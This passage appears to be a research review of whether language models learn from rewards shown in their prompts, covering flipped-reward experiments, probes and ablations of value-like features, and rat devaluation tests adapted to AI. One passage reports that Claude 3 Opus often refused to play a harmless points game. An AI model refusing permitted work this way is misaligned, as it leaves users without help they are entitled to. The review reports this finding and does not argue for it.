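Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect, raising the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to more than 13%. Kwon and colleagues conclude that position matters more than reward. But moving the worst attempt there raised its copying rate only from 2.5% to 3.2%. The effect of position must therefore depend on another difference between the two attempts, which could be the score or the quality of the program itself.

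One result in their appendix suggests that reasoning may help. When the model wrote a short thought before its program, it copied the best attempt in 5.7% of cases and the worst in 1.3%, compared with 3.0% and 2.5% without the thought. This fits Monea and colleagues' suggestion about explicit reasoning. But they didn't test reasoning without scores, so the model may have used the thought to judge the programs for itself.

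### Why do the results differ?

The clearest comparison comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested by both Monea and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues. In Monea's test on Banking77, where any of the model's past guesses could appear in the prompt, it reached 45.8% accuracy with true feedback and 28.2% with inverted feedback. In Kwon's test on ScienceWorld, true and flipped rewards gave indistinguishable results. Filtering does not explain this difference, since neither comparison used it. Nor can the model simply be too weak to read rewards, since inverting them lowered its accuracy on Banking77.

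The task is a more likely explanation. In Banking77, the model needs to know which intents go with which queries, and a wrong guess gives it a misleading example unless it uses the feedback. In the programming experiments, the model receives the same problem again with several draft solutions, which can be useful with or without scores.

Scores also vary in how much information they give. A 60% pass rate on a program's tests shows that the program has a mistake, but not where it is. The step-by-step rewards in the Game of 24 are much more specific. In the third sample attempt, they show that the first two steps were fine and the last was not. But ScienceWorld also rewards individual steps, and Kwon and colleagues found no clear benefit from true scores there.

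Wording probably accounts for part of the difference. Monea and colleagues told the model in plain English that an answer was correct or wrong, while Kwon and colleagues mostly used numbers. When they replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" and "success", the model then performed worse with flipped rewards than with true ones. In the copying experiment, however, these words did not lead the model to favor the best attempt, which it reproduced in 2.1% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the worst.

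The instructions might also matter. Song and colleagues told the model to aim for higher rewards, whereas Kwon and colleagues' programming prompt only presented earlier attempts with their success rates and asked for code. But in their ScienceWorld prompt, Kwon and colleagues did tell the model to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid those with low ones, and this was not enough to separate the results with true rewards from those with random rewards.

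In the experiment with identical attempts, stronger models benefited more from seeing attempts but showed no sign of depending more on the scores. GPT-5-mini improved on 23 of the 30 HumanEval+ problems and the much smaller Qwen-3-4B improved on 5, but each had only one reward-sensitive problem. Ties could hide a trend toward greater dependence on scores, and Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters. Monea and colleagues found that larger models ended up more accurate. On Banking77, accuracy rose from 14.6% to 36.4% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion parameters) and from 21.2% to 79.4% for the largest (72 billion). That comparison used only correct guesses, so it measures learning from filtered examples and not the ability to read rewards.

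The number of attempts in the prompt also differed. Song and colleagues included as many as would fit, and found that a short history reduced performance. Kwon and colleagues used at most ten. A model may need more than ten scored attempts to tell what separates good ones from bad ones.

Finally, the running maximum favours methods that give varied answers. Suppose one method always gives the same answer to a given puzzle and is right on 30% of puzzles. Another has an independent 30% chance of being right on every attempt. Both average 30% per attempt, but after 50 attempts the first has solved 30% of the puzzles and the second nearly all of them. Song and colleagues' main ablation results use the running maximum, while Kwon and colleagues averaged the score of each attempt. If removing rewards also made the answers less varied, the running maximum could exaggerate the effect of removing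 them. It does not explain the whole advantage of Song and colleagues' method, which also did better when they compared individual attempts.

The task is the best supported of these explanations, because the same model used feedback in one setting and showed no clear use of it in another. The other differences occurred together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Flipping the scores in the Game of 24 while keeping the model and the instructions the same would help separate their effects.

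### Reinforcement learning or imitation?

Song and colleagues argue that language models perform reinforcement learning in context. Their evidence, which they call a "duck test", is that the model's rewards rise, it balances exploration against exploitation, and it does better with a longer history and worse without rewards. Kwon and colleagues argue that the process is ordinary in-context learning from examples. They compare their results with those of Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), who found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that examples in a prompt could help a model even when the labels were random.

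Several parts of the duck test do not distinguish the two views, because a model that imitates earlier attempts could also improve as its history grew, and one that received alternating instructions to explore and exploit would alternate between them. The effect of the rewards is more informative. If in-context reinforcement learning means improvement from the recorded rewards, then improvement that continues unchanged with random rewards does not qualify. By this standard, Monea and colleagues' unfiltered comparison provides some evidence of in-context reinforcement learning, because true feedback helped more than no feedback or inverted feedback. Most of the improvement on Kwon and colleagues' tasks does not qualify, although the shifts in copying show that the scores had some influence. Song and colleagues also found attention heads, small components of the network, whose activity varied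 with the reward.

If a language model improves when the rewards in its prompt are random, it didn't need the information in those rewards, but the improvement doesn't show whether it was using a reinforcement learning algorithm. Language models can also improve when training updates their weights using random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which two versions of the same language model, taken from different points in its earlier training, received identical answers and identical random rewards, and one improved more than the other on average. An algorithm can therefore be reinforcement learning in form while the improvement comes from something other than the information in the reward.

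There is also a mathematical reason to be careful with the label. Let π₀ be a model's policy before something is added to its prompt, and π′ its policy afterwards. A theorem in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) states that, as long as both policies give every action a positive probability, some reward function exists for which

β log (π′(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) ∝ A(s, a)

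A(s, a) is the advantage of action a in situation s, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average there, and β is a positive constant. If the new text raises the probability of one action from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers that of the only alternative from 0.8 to 0.6, the natural logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.69 and −0.29. In the reward function that fits this change, the first action is better than average and the second is worse.

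The theorem applies to any change in the prompt, such as a request to talk like a pirate, so the resulting change in a model's behaviour can always be described as an improvement according to some reward function. This suggests that the model learned from the rewards in its prompt only if that function matches them. Flipping those rewards is a direct way to check.

The match was close in one case from the same work. An agent moved to the left end of a row of cells to collect a key, then to the right end to open a door. A language model acting as a "reflector" read what happened after each action, including the rewards, and wrote advice about that action. When the acting model read the advice, the changes in its probabilities closely followed the true advantages of the actions. Estimating the advantages this way took about a hundredth as many trial runs as averaging the returns. However, the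 reflector had already turned the rewards into advice before the acting model chose.

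## Do these networks represent reward as value?

Swapping true scores for false ones shows whether a network's behaviour depends on the scores, but not what the network computes from them. Two networks could make the same choices even if one keeps an estimate of how good each option is and the other only looks up similar past cases. In the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons' activity tracks the current value of a food. Showing that a network represents value in a comparable way requires measuring its internal activity.

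Suppose a network has pulled arm A of a bandit ten times and won 1 on five of those pulls. It pulls A again, and the context gains the line "arm A, reward 1". An internal state could now carry any of these quantities:

- The number shown is the reward in the context, here 1.
- An expectation of future reward is an estimate of what the next pull of A will bring. A simple average gives 5/10 = 0.5 before the new result and 6/11, or about 0.55, after it.
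- A prediction error is the reward minus the earlier expectation, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- A value that controls choice is an expectation that the network uses to select its action. If an experimenter lowered the internal estimate for A below the one for B, the network would switch to B.

The reward shown in the input, the reward the network expects, and a value that controls its choices can be hard to tell apart. If arm A has given a reward of 1 on every pull, the reward shown and the expected reward are both 1, so an internal state that matches one also matches the other. An experiment needs a task in which they differ. Measurement alone can't distinguish a value that controls choice from an expectation that has no influence on the network's actions, because both are the same size. The experimenter has to change the value and see what the network does.

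### Finding a quantity and testing its use

A transformer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. The language model Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each of its hidden states has 8,192 entries. Researchers often study hidden states by training a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict some quantity from them. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that quantity.

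A network may not use the information that a probe recovers from it. For example, a hidden state might contain the number of wins from arm A in one place and the number of pulls in another. A probe could learn to divide wins by pulls and so recover the expected reward, even if the network never does the division. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama a random walk through 15 linked places in three clusters and asked it to predict each next place. From about the 20th layer, a probe could identify the places that connected one cluster to another, although the model didn't need this information for its predictions.

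Networks also tend to spread one concept over many entries and to use one entry for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the hidden state h as a list of features z, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds the hidden state from those features as h̃. Its training minimises

L = ‖h − h̃‖² + β‖z‖₁²

The loss grows with the error in the rebuilt state and with the total size of the features, so training favours accurate descriptions that use few features. Researchers can then check whether any single feature rises and falls with a quantity such as the prediction error.

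Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by ablating it (setting it to zero while the network runs) or forcing it to some other value. A change in behaviour is evidence that the network uses the feature, provided that ablating other features of similar size does less damage. But a feature may carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes all of them at once.

### Attention to high and low scores

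Song and colleagues tested whether rewards shown in a prompt affect attention heads in the language model Qwen3-32B. For each of 100 writing tasks, they put five of the model's earlier answers in a prompt and randomly labelled each answer with a reward of 1 or 10. A comparison prompt contained the same answers, all labelled 1. For each of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, they measured the attention to each answer, subtracted the attention to the same answer in the comparison prompt, and correlated the difference with the label.

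The correlation was statistically significant for 597 heads, or 29.1%, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of the 597, 249 attended more to answers labelled 10 and 348 to answers labelled 1. Significant heads were more than twice as common in the earliest of these layers as in those nearest the output.

The labels were unrelated to the quality of the answers, so quality can't explain the pattern, and the labels evidently changed the attention. But Song and colleagues did not ablate any of the heads, so they showed only a correlation between reward and attention and established no link to what the model wrote next. Many of the effects may also be small, because with 500 observations per head, a correlation of about 0.09 passes the significance threshold while accounting for less than 1% of the variation in attention.

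Some heads might respond to the number 10 regardless of the word before it. Running the same prompts with "Page" in place of "Reward" would help test this. The experiment establishes that the number shown affects the model's internal processing, but not whether the model represents that number as good or bad.

### Prediction errors in Llama

Demircan and colleagues used a task in which the prediction error differs from the number shown. Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, called Apple and Orange, and always earned 0 for this move. It then chose left or right again and received a reward. The temporal-difference error for a move is

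δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return from action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state s′. Suppose the estimates are 4 for going left and 10 for the best action in the Apple state. Without discounting, the error on entering Apple is 0 + 10 − 4 = 6, although the reward shown is 0.

Llama did better than chance and often found the best route, but the smaller 8B version did not improve. A Q-learning program, which uses δ to update its estimates after each move, predicted Llama's choices better than a version that considered only immediate rewards. A model in which Llama just repeats its most frequent past actions was worse than chance at predicting the choices, so copying doesn't explain them.

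The researchers then compared the autoencoder's features with the errors of the Q-learning program. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The feature also jumped when they changed the rewards or the routes partway through a run. Setting it to zero made Llama's choices worse and less like Q-learning. Forcing it to −10 made later features match both the expectations and the errors less closely.

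This is much better evidence of use than a correlation, though the control could be stronger. For comparison, Demircan and colleagues ablated the feature in the same layer that was least correlated with the error. That feature might rarely be active, in which case removing it would have little effect regardless of what it represented. An equally active feature would have been a fairer comparison.

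In another task, Llama read the histories of 50 Q-learning agents moving around a 5×5 grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Zeroing four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' errors, made the predictions significantly worse, while control ablations made little difference. But the expectations in this task belonged to the agents, and Llama could track them without valuing the rewards itself.

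The random walk contained no rewards, but Llama still had features that resembled prediction errors. Temporal-difference learning can estimate how often one place will follow another, with visits to places taking the role of rewards. One feature had a correlation of 0.60 with the errors from this learning. Ablating it reduced Llama's accuracy at predicting the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy is about 25%, because most places have four neighbours. A feature can therefore work like a prediction error without being related to reward.

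Demircan and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for each of the three tasks, so they can't say whether Llama uses the same features across them. They studied one family of models, and they have not worked out how the network computes the errors.

### Networks trained to learn from rewards

Values might be easier to find in networks trained specifically to use rewards in their context. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer method, in which a network learns to predict the best action from a record of exploration. They used 5×5 grids and branching mazes, and tested the network in new ones with unfamiliar observations. In the grids, the network needed only one encounter with the reward to perform nearly optimally. When the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took a shortcut in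 over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

The network does not seem to work out a value for each place the way Q-learning does. Fang and Rajan ran Q-learning on the same records from the branching mazes. Q-learning did about as well as the network from places that the record showed before a reward, but worse from places that appeared only after the last reward. No recorded path led from those places to the reward, so Q-learning could not pass value back to them. The network had apparently learned that moves can be reversed.

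Fang and Rajan analyzed the network's internal states and concluded that it uses neither standard value learning nor standard planning. It stores intermediate results at the positions of earlier steps in the record and retrieves them when it has to act. A network can therefore use an input reward very well without building the table of values that a textbook method would. This one was trained only to choose the best action, which it can do using directions to the goal.

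The target return given to a decision transformer may have little effect, as Yang and Zhang found with HalfCheetah. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) reports that the policy needs only the current target, and that including earlier targets is unnecessary in theory and worsens performance in practice. A model that receives only the current target can't recover past rewards from the drops between targets. It therefore lacks the most direct way to compute a prediction error, but apparently performs better.

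Yang and Zhang's method uses a critic that estimates value to guide the transformer's training. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the transformer's choice approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without limit. But the explicit estimate is in the critic, and the transformer could learn the right order of actions for different targets without computing its own.

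### Predicting success when no reward is shown

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models that answer questions without any reward in the prompt. They trained a probe to predict from the hidden state whether an answer would be correct (1) or wrong (0), and tested it just before the model produced its first word. The probe predicted about as well after they removed all but its most important inputs, leaving less than 1% of the hidden state's entries. They call these remaining entries "value neurons".

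Given one question that the model will answer correctly and one that it won't, the probe ranks them in the right order about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Ranking by question length alone is right 62% of the time, and for the smallest model it does better than the probe on both sets, so part of what the probe finds may be a rough estimate of difficulty. On a further set of mathematics problems, the probe's ranking is mostly right more than 80% of the time by the end of the answer.

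To test whether a model needs these entries, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. They used a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning, which normally solves 75.2% of the MATH500 mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy after each ablation, along with results for three other ways of choosing 1% of the entries, including a similar probe trained to predict the next word and Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network.

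| Layer | Success probe | Random | Next-word probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 65.8% |

Ablating the value neurons does large damage, but the reason is uncertain. Some entries of a hidden state have very large values, and zeroing them can disrupt a network whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the value neurons may overlap with such entries, which would confound the result. In layer 2, they ablated four kinds of entries already known to be unusually large or influential. The largest resulting drop on MATH500 was 9.4 percentage points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. They also warn that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons. They credit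 an independent replication by Nell Watson with improving their understanding of the results. They describe the evidence as preliminary, but write in their conclusion that the experiments "confirm" a specific link to reward.

Their main argument for that link is that ablation in layer 2 hurt reasoning but not factual recall. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one set of factual questions and fell by 3.0 on another. But mathematical answers are usually much longer than factual ones, which gives errors more chances to occur. If ablation caused a fatal mistake at 0.2% of tokens, a 10-token answer would avoid one 98% of the time and a 400-token answer about 45% of the time. Comparing tasks with answers of equal length would control for this.

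Even a perfectly specific ablation would show only that the model needs these entries to reason well, not that it uses their forecast of success. To test this, an experimenter could raise or lower the forecast and see whether the model persists with an approach or abandons it. Xu and colleagues suggest this kind of steering as a next step.

They also looked for "dopamine neurons" that carry prediction errors. After each paragraph of an answer, they estimated the chance of success by having the model complete the answer several times. If the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over a paragraph, the error is about 0.5. Across the layers of one model, the probe's predictions of these errors had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the estimates, after excluding paragraphs in which the chance changed by 0.3 or less. Still, when a search program used the probe from the best layer to choose among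 four possible continuations, average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choices. The probe's predictions were therefore good enough to guide reasoning, but the model itself may not use this information.

Reinforcement learning did not create all of this structure. Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with the version in the ablation experiment and identified the 1% of entries in each that were most useful for predicting success. The overlap implies that about 44% of these entries were the same, compared with about 1% by chance. A network can therefore represent expected success without a reward in its input, and apparently before any reinforcement learning. Whether to call this an expected reward is partly a matter of wording. If a training program rewards correct answers, a prediction that an answer will be correct is also a prediction of reward,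 but the model could make the same prediction if nobody rewarded correct answers.

### A direction for good and bad

*How's it going reinforcement learning in language models*, a summary of work at New York University in collaboration with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, comes closer to finding a value that affects behaviour. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models in a maze of emoji, where one emoji brought a positive reward, one a negative reward and one neither. They chose emoji without clear emotional associations, and the main effects remained when they swapped the rewarded and punished ones.

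In the trained models, moving towards the rewarded emoji and moving towards the punished one shifted the hidden state in roughly opposite directions. Pushing the hidden state along these directions during other tasks changed the sentiment of the models' answers, their confidence, how often they backtracked and how often they refused requests. The state also moved in the "rewarded" direction when a model answered mathematics or general-knowledge questions correctly. This pattern held among answers with similar confidence, so confidence doesn't fully explain it.

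Pushing models along this direction had the same effects even when they had never been in the maze, so training seems to have used a direction that already existed. The researchers call it a "functional welfare" axis, meaning that it reflects how well the system is achieving its goals, as far as behaviour can show. They make no claim about consciousness.

This experiment changes a good–bad signal and observes the behaviour that follows, as a test of whether a value controls behaviour must do. But the artificial change may be far larger than any that occurs in normal operation, and a general shift in tone or confidence isn't the same as choosing an option because it is worth more. In a reply to a comment, the summary's author doubted that the models "liked" the rewarded emoji outside the maze and noted that the team had not studied this rigorously. The author also didn't know whether the direction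 tracks the total reward over an attempt.

### Which kinds of representation do the studies establish?

None of these studies clearly shows that a network represents a value that controls its choices. To show this, researchers would have to change the network's value estimate for one option and then see the network switch to another.

| Work | Best-supported kind of representation | Evidence that it affects behaviour |
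|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | The number shown | None, because they ablated no heads |
| Demircan and colleagues | Prediction error; also an expectation of future reward, by correlation | Ablating error features made choices and predictions worse |
| Fang and Rajan | None of the four; the network uses rewards through other stored results | The network reaches the reward without standard value learning |
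| *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* | None of the four; the target is an input | Removing earlier targets improved performance |
| Yang and Zhang | An expectation of future reward, in the separate critic | The critic shapes the transformer's choices during training |
| Xu and colleagues | An expectation of success, with weaker evidence for prediction errors | Ablation damaged reasoning, for uncertain reasons |
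| *How's it going reinforcement learning in language models* | A general good–bad signal, not shown to match an expected amount of reward | Pushing the signal changed confidence, backtracking and refusals |

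## Would these systems pass the tests of goal-directed action used on animals?

Animal psychologists have long run a version of the experiment that is missing for networks, in which someone lowers the value of one option and checks whether the choice changes. They couldn't directly lower a rat's estimate of a food's value, so they made the food itself unattractive and watched what the rat did. This method works for networks too, and it doesn't require knowing where a network stores a value, or whether it stores one at all.

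### Making food worthless to a rat

In the classic experiment, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. The rats also received a second kind from time to time, regardless of what they did. The experimenters then taught the rats to avoid one kind by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. For some rats this was the kind they had worked for, and for others it was the free kind. In the final test, pressing the lever produced no food. Rats that now disliked the pellets they had worked for pressed less than rats that disliked the free ones.

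Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. No food arrived in the test, so the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings this pellet and that this pellet is disgusting.

Experimenters can also use each rat as its own control. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats worked for two rewards, food pellets and a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. On one day of each two-day cycle, a rat received one reward followed by lithium chloride, which causes nausea. On the other day, it received the other reward followed by harmless salt water. From the second cycle onwards, the rats received these treatments in the test chamber with the levers retracted, so they could not associate the nausea with pressing. If a rat then pressed less only for the devalued reward, general sickness could not explain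 the drop.

Habits give a different result. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets in the presence of each of two stimuli. Lithium chloride then gave some of them an aversion to the pellets, and they ate far fewer. In a test without food, these rats pressed the correct lever about as much as untreated rats did. They pressed less only once pressing produced pellets again. A machine that changes its behaviour only after receiving the new outcome may likewise be learning in the ordinary way, without having had the outcome as a goal.

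Balleine and Dickinson (1998) tested whether rats know what their actions achieve, using a method called contingency degradation. Rats earned two foods with two different actions. The experimenters then also delivered one of the foods without any action, so that it arrived as often when the rats did nothing as when they acted. The rats reduced the action that earned this food more than they reduced the other.

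Suppose pressing a lever brings food with probability 0.05, and the experimenter adds free food so that a moment without a press also brings food with probability 0.05. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a process that strengthens whatever comes before food would go on strengthening the press. But pressing no longer raises the chance of food, so an animal that presses in order to get food has no reason to press.

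### A choice in two steps

Devaluation usually gives one result per animal. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task in which the values keep changing, so each trial is a small test.

Seventeen people chose between two Tibetan characters that meant nothing to them. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other character's screen 30% of the time. On the coloured screen they made a second choice, which could win them money, and each option's chance of winning changed slowly over 201 trials.

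The informative trials are those in which a character leads to its less likely screen and the person then wins. Someone who repeats whatever choice came before a win will choose the same character again, a strategy researchers call model-free. A model-based strategy uses an internal record, the model, of which action leads to which state. A person using it will switch to the other character, which is more likely to lead back to the screen where they just won.

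People used both model-free and model-based values. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen. In the combined model that best fitted the choices, model-free values had a median weight of 61% and model-based values 39%. Model-based choice was clear in 10 of the 17 people. Activity in the ventral striatum, which neuroscientists had linked to model-free prediction errors, reflected a similar mixture.

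Rolls also calls his own theory model-based, because it involves making predictions and correcting errors in them. This looser use of the term would include a habit-learning program that updates its estimates from prediction errors, even though Daw and colleagues' task would show that program to be model-free.

### The same task with fixed weights

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) gave a version of the two-step task to a recurrent network with 48 memory units. The network again received its last action and reward as inputs. Action A₁ led to state S₁ with probability 0.8 and to S₂ with probability 0.2, and action A₂ did the reverse. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. At the start of each trial, there was a 2.5% chance that these reward probabilities would swap.

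Here is what a planner would do after an unusual trial. It starts with no idea which state is the good one, chooses A₁, lands in S₂ and receives a reward. This makes S₂ the good state with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. If we ignore the small chance of a swap, S₂ is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and S₁ is worth 0.18. The values of the two actions are therefore

A₁: 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.82 ≈ 0.31

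A₂: 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 ≈ 0.69

The planner switches to A₂, although A₁ is the action that came before the reward.

Wang and colleagues trained the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each and then tested it with its weights fixed. It too showed the model-based pattern, in all eight training runs, but unlike Daw's participants it showed no model-free component. The algorithm that trained it was model-free, so a simple weight update had produced a network that learns from its inputs in a more sophisticated way.

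The researchers also calculated the network's prediction errors from its estimate of future reward, which it outputs alongside each action because the training algorithm needs it. In the one network analyzed, out of eight, these errors closely matched those of a planning program (r² = 0.89). The part of the model-free errors that a planner does not share explained essentially none of the variation in the network's errors. This is limited evidence about goals, because training had shaped the estimate to predict reward. The network also doesn't use the estimate to select actions, so its accuracy doesn't show that it guides choice.

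The two-step result may not amount to passing a devaluation test, because four fixed rules would produce the same pattern: after a reward in S₁ or a failure in S₂, choose A₁, and after a reward in S₂ or a failure in S₁, choose A₂. A network could follow these rules without any record of which action leads to which state. If it kept a running tally of rewards and failures in each state, earlier trials would also influence its choices. The network had a million training trials, all with the same transition probabilities, in which to learn something like this. Its switches could therefore be habits, like those of an animal that has practised responding to a change of value.

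Changing the transitions would help distinguish planning from rule-following. If A₁ began to lead mostly to S₂, a planner that had observed this would choose A₁ when S₂ was good, whereas the four rules would still produce A₂. For a fair test, the network would have to be trained on varied transitions, so that tracking them was useful during training, and then tested on combinations it had not encountered.

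In another simulation by Wang and colleagues, each trial presented one of two cues. Only one cue led to a reward, and the cues sometimes swapped roles. After a single surprising result with one cue, the network's expectation for the other also changed, before that cue appeared again. Dopamine neurons in monkeys show a similar effect. A devaluation test requires this kind of immediate change in expected value without direct experience. However, the network's training had again included many such reversals, and the simulation showed a change in expectation rather than in a free choice.

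In another simulation, researchers altered the reward signal. The network chose between a safe arm that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky arm that gave a reward of 4 with a probability of 0.125 or 0.5. In this version, the part of the network that selects actions received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. The network chose the risky arm less often when the researchers subtracted 4 from this input after each risky choice that was rewarded, and more often when they added 1 after each risky choice that was not. Rats behave similarly when experimenters block or trigger dopamine release at the corresponding moments. Because the network's weights were fixed, the altered signal could only have affected its choices as information about the arm. This shows more directly than most of the interpretability studies that an input controls the network's choices, but it doesn't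 show whether the network converts that input into a value.

### Trading points for pain and pleasure

Animals also show what matters to them when they give up one good for another. Hermit crabs, for example, left a high-quality shell at an average shock of 17.7 volts, but left a poor one at only 15 volts. Keeling, Street and colleagues adapted this method for nine language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024).

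The prompt described a game in which the model's goal was to maximise points, and answering 1, 2 or 3 would earn that many. In one experiment, the prompt added that choosing 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In a second experiment, the prompt said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Each version ran 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

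On at least one scale, four models switched from choosing the most points to choosing less pain or more pleasure as the stated intensity rose. The table gives the intensity at which each model began giving up the maximum number of points in most of its answers, ignoring isolated exceptions.

| Model | Pain, 1–10 | Pain, in words | Pleasure, 1–10 | Pleasure, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | "moderate" | Never | Never |
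| GPT-4o | 3 | Every level | 5 | "intense" |
| Command R+ | 6 | "very intense" | 5 | "intense" |
| GPT-4o mini | Every level | Every level | Every level | "intense" |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched sharply, choosing option 3 in all 50 runs at pain level 2, in 15 runs at level 3, and in none at level 4. Command R+ was less consistent. It avoided option 3 when the pain was "extremely intense" but chose it again when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it did not treat "excruciating" as the stronger term.

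The remaining models made no such switch. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain but did not give up points for any pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B became somewhat less likely to choose 3 as the pain rating rose, but still chose it in 34 of 50 runs at the maximum rating. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play, including in every run that offered "extremely intense" pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness explains much of this. If so, a refusal reflects a rule against discussing harm, and we can infer little from it about how the model weighs pain.

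The obvious objection is that the models merely understood a story. When a model answered 3, nothing painful happened and it received no points. A person could work out from the prompt, without feeling anything, that a pain of 2 is worth putting up with for a point and a pain of 9 is not. Keeling and colleagues describe a version of this view in which a model represents how strongly pain motivates people but is not itself motivated by it. They leave open whether that view or a stronger one is right.

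The gradual response rules out the simplest explanation, that the models avoid anything called pain. It doesn't rule out that they are responding from an understanding of the pain scale, which includes understanding that 9 is worse than 2. One control could ask the model to choose on behalf of another player who will feel the pain, and a second could say that the player is a robot that cannot feel. If the thresholds stayed the same for the other player and disappeared for the robot, a general understanding of pain would be enough to explain them.

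In Rolls's terms, an instrumental reinforcer also has to affect later actions. In this game the pain never occurs, and each run is separate, so there is no later action for it to change. The experiment shows that a described outcome can outweigh an instruction for some models.

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) looks for the source of such choices inside one model, Gemma-2-9B-it. A linear probe of the model's internal activity perfectly separated prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure, even in the earliest layers analysed. The paper rightly interprets this result with caution, since a probe could achieve a perfect score by detecting the words "pain" and "pleasure". It also suggests that the model combines the points and the stated pain or pleasure at the place in the prompt where the options appear. A representation that combined them would be closer to a common scale of value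 than one that only distinguished the two words.

### Devaluation tests for machines

None of these experiments made a reward worthless outside the task and then recorded a system's first free choice. The design of such a test depends on the form in which the system receives its reward.

For a language model, the simplest version of the test is to let it earn points for several rounds and then tell it that the points are worthless. The result would be hard to interpret, because a model that stops may have taken the statement as a request to stop, and one that continues may still be following its original instructions.

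A better design copies the experiments with two foods. One action earns blue points and another earns red points, and both can buy the same prize. After several rounds, a notice that mentions neither action announces that blue points no longer buy anything. The model chooses again without seeing more results. If the model drops only the action that earned blue points, it has used both what the action earns and what those points are now worth, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. If it drops both actions, the notice has worked as a general signal to stop. If it drops neither, it may be repeating what scored well earlier. A notice about green points, which neither action earns, would serve as a control.

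Even a clear pass might show only comprehension, because the model might give a stranger the same advice. A stricter test would omit the notice and let the model try to spend some blue points in a separate exchange, where it gets nothing for them. The closest existing result is from Kwon and colleagues, who flipped the scores, but this changed the record of how well each attempt had done rather than what a good score was worth.

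To test a distilled network, the experimenter should edit the rewards already in its context and look at the first action after that. In the Dark Room task, this could mean changing the goal square's reward from 1 to −1. If the network had to step on the square to discover the change, leaving it afterwards would show only that the network can learn from the new result, like the rats that stopped pressing once the pellets returned.

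Suppose a bandit's context records ten pulls of arm A with eight rewards of 1, and ten pulls of arm B with three. The averages are 0.8 and 0.3, so A is better. Changing every 1 to −1 makes the averages −0.8 and −0.3, so B is better. A network that uses the numbers as values should switch to B at once, while one that has learned to return to wherever something other than 0 appeared should stay with A. Training would have to include negative rewards, since otherwise the network might fail only because it had not been trained on them. The odd–even bandit moved the rewards between arms but kept higher numbers better, so it didn't test this.

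Even a network that passed would not have shown everything the rats did. A rat can recognise a pellet as the same food and still find it disgusting, but for a distilled network the reward of 1 is both the outcome and its value. Editing the number therefore changes the evidence about the arm, and there is no separate outcome to devalue. The tasks could separate the two by using red and blue coins as rewards, with another input giving the current value of each colour. The final test would need a combination of coins, arms and values that the network had not encountered in training.

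Contingency degradation would be easier to run on the same network. The program could insert steps in which the network receives a reward without pulling an arm. If the network copies UCB, which estimates each arm's payout only from pulls of that arm, it should keep pulling as before. To show that it had learned that pulling no longer adds reward, the network would need "wait" as one of its actions.

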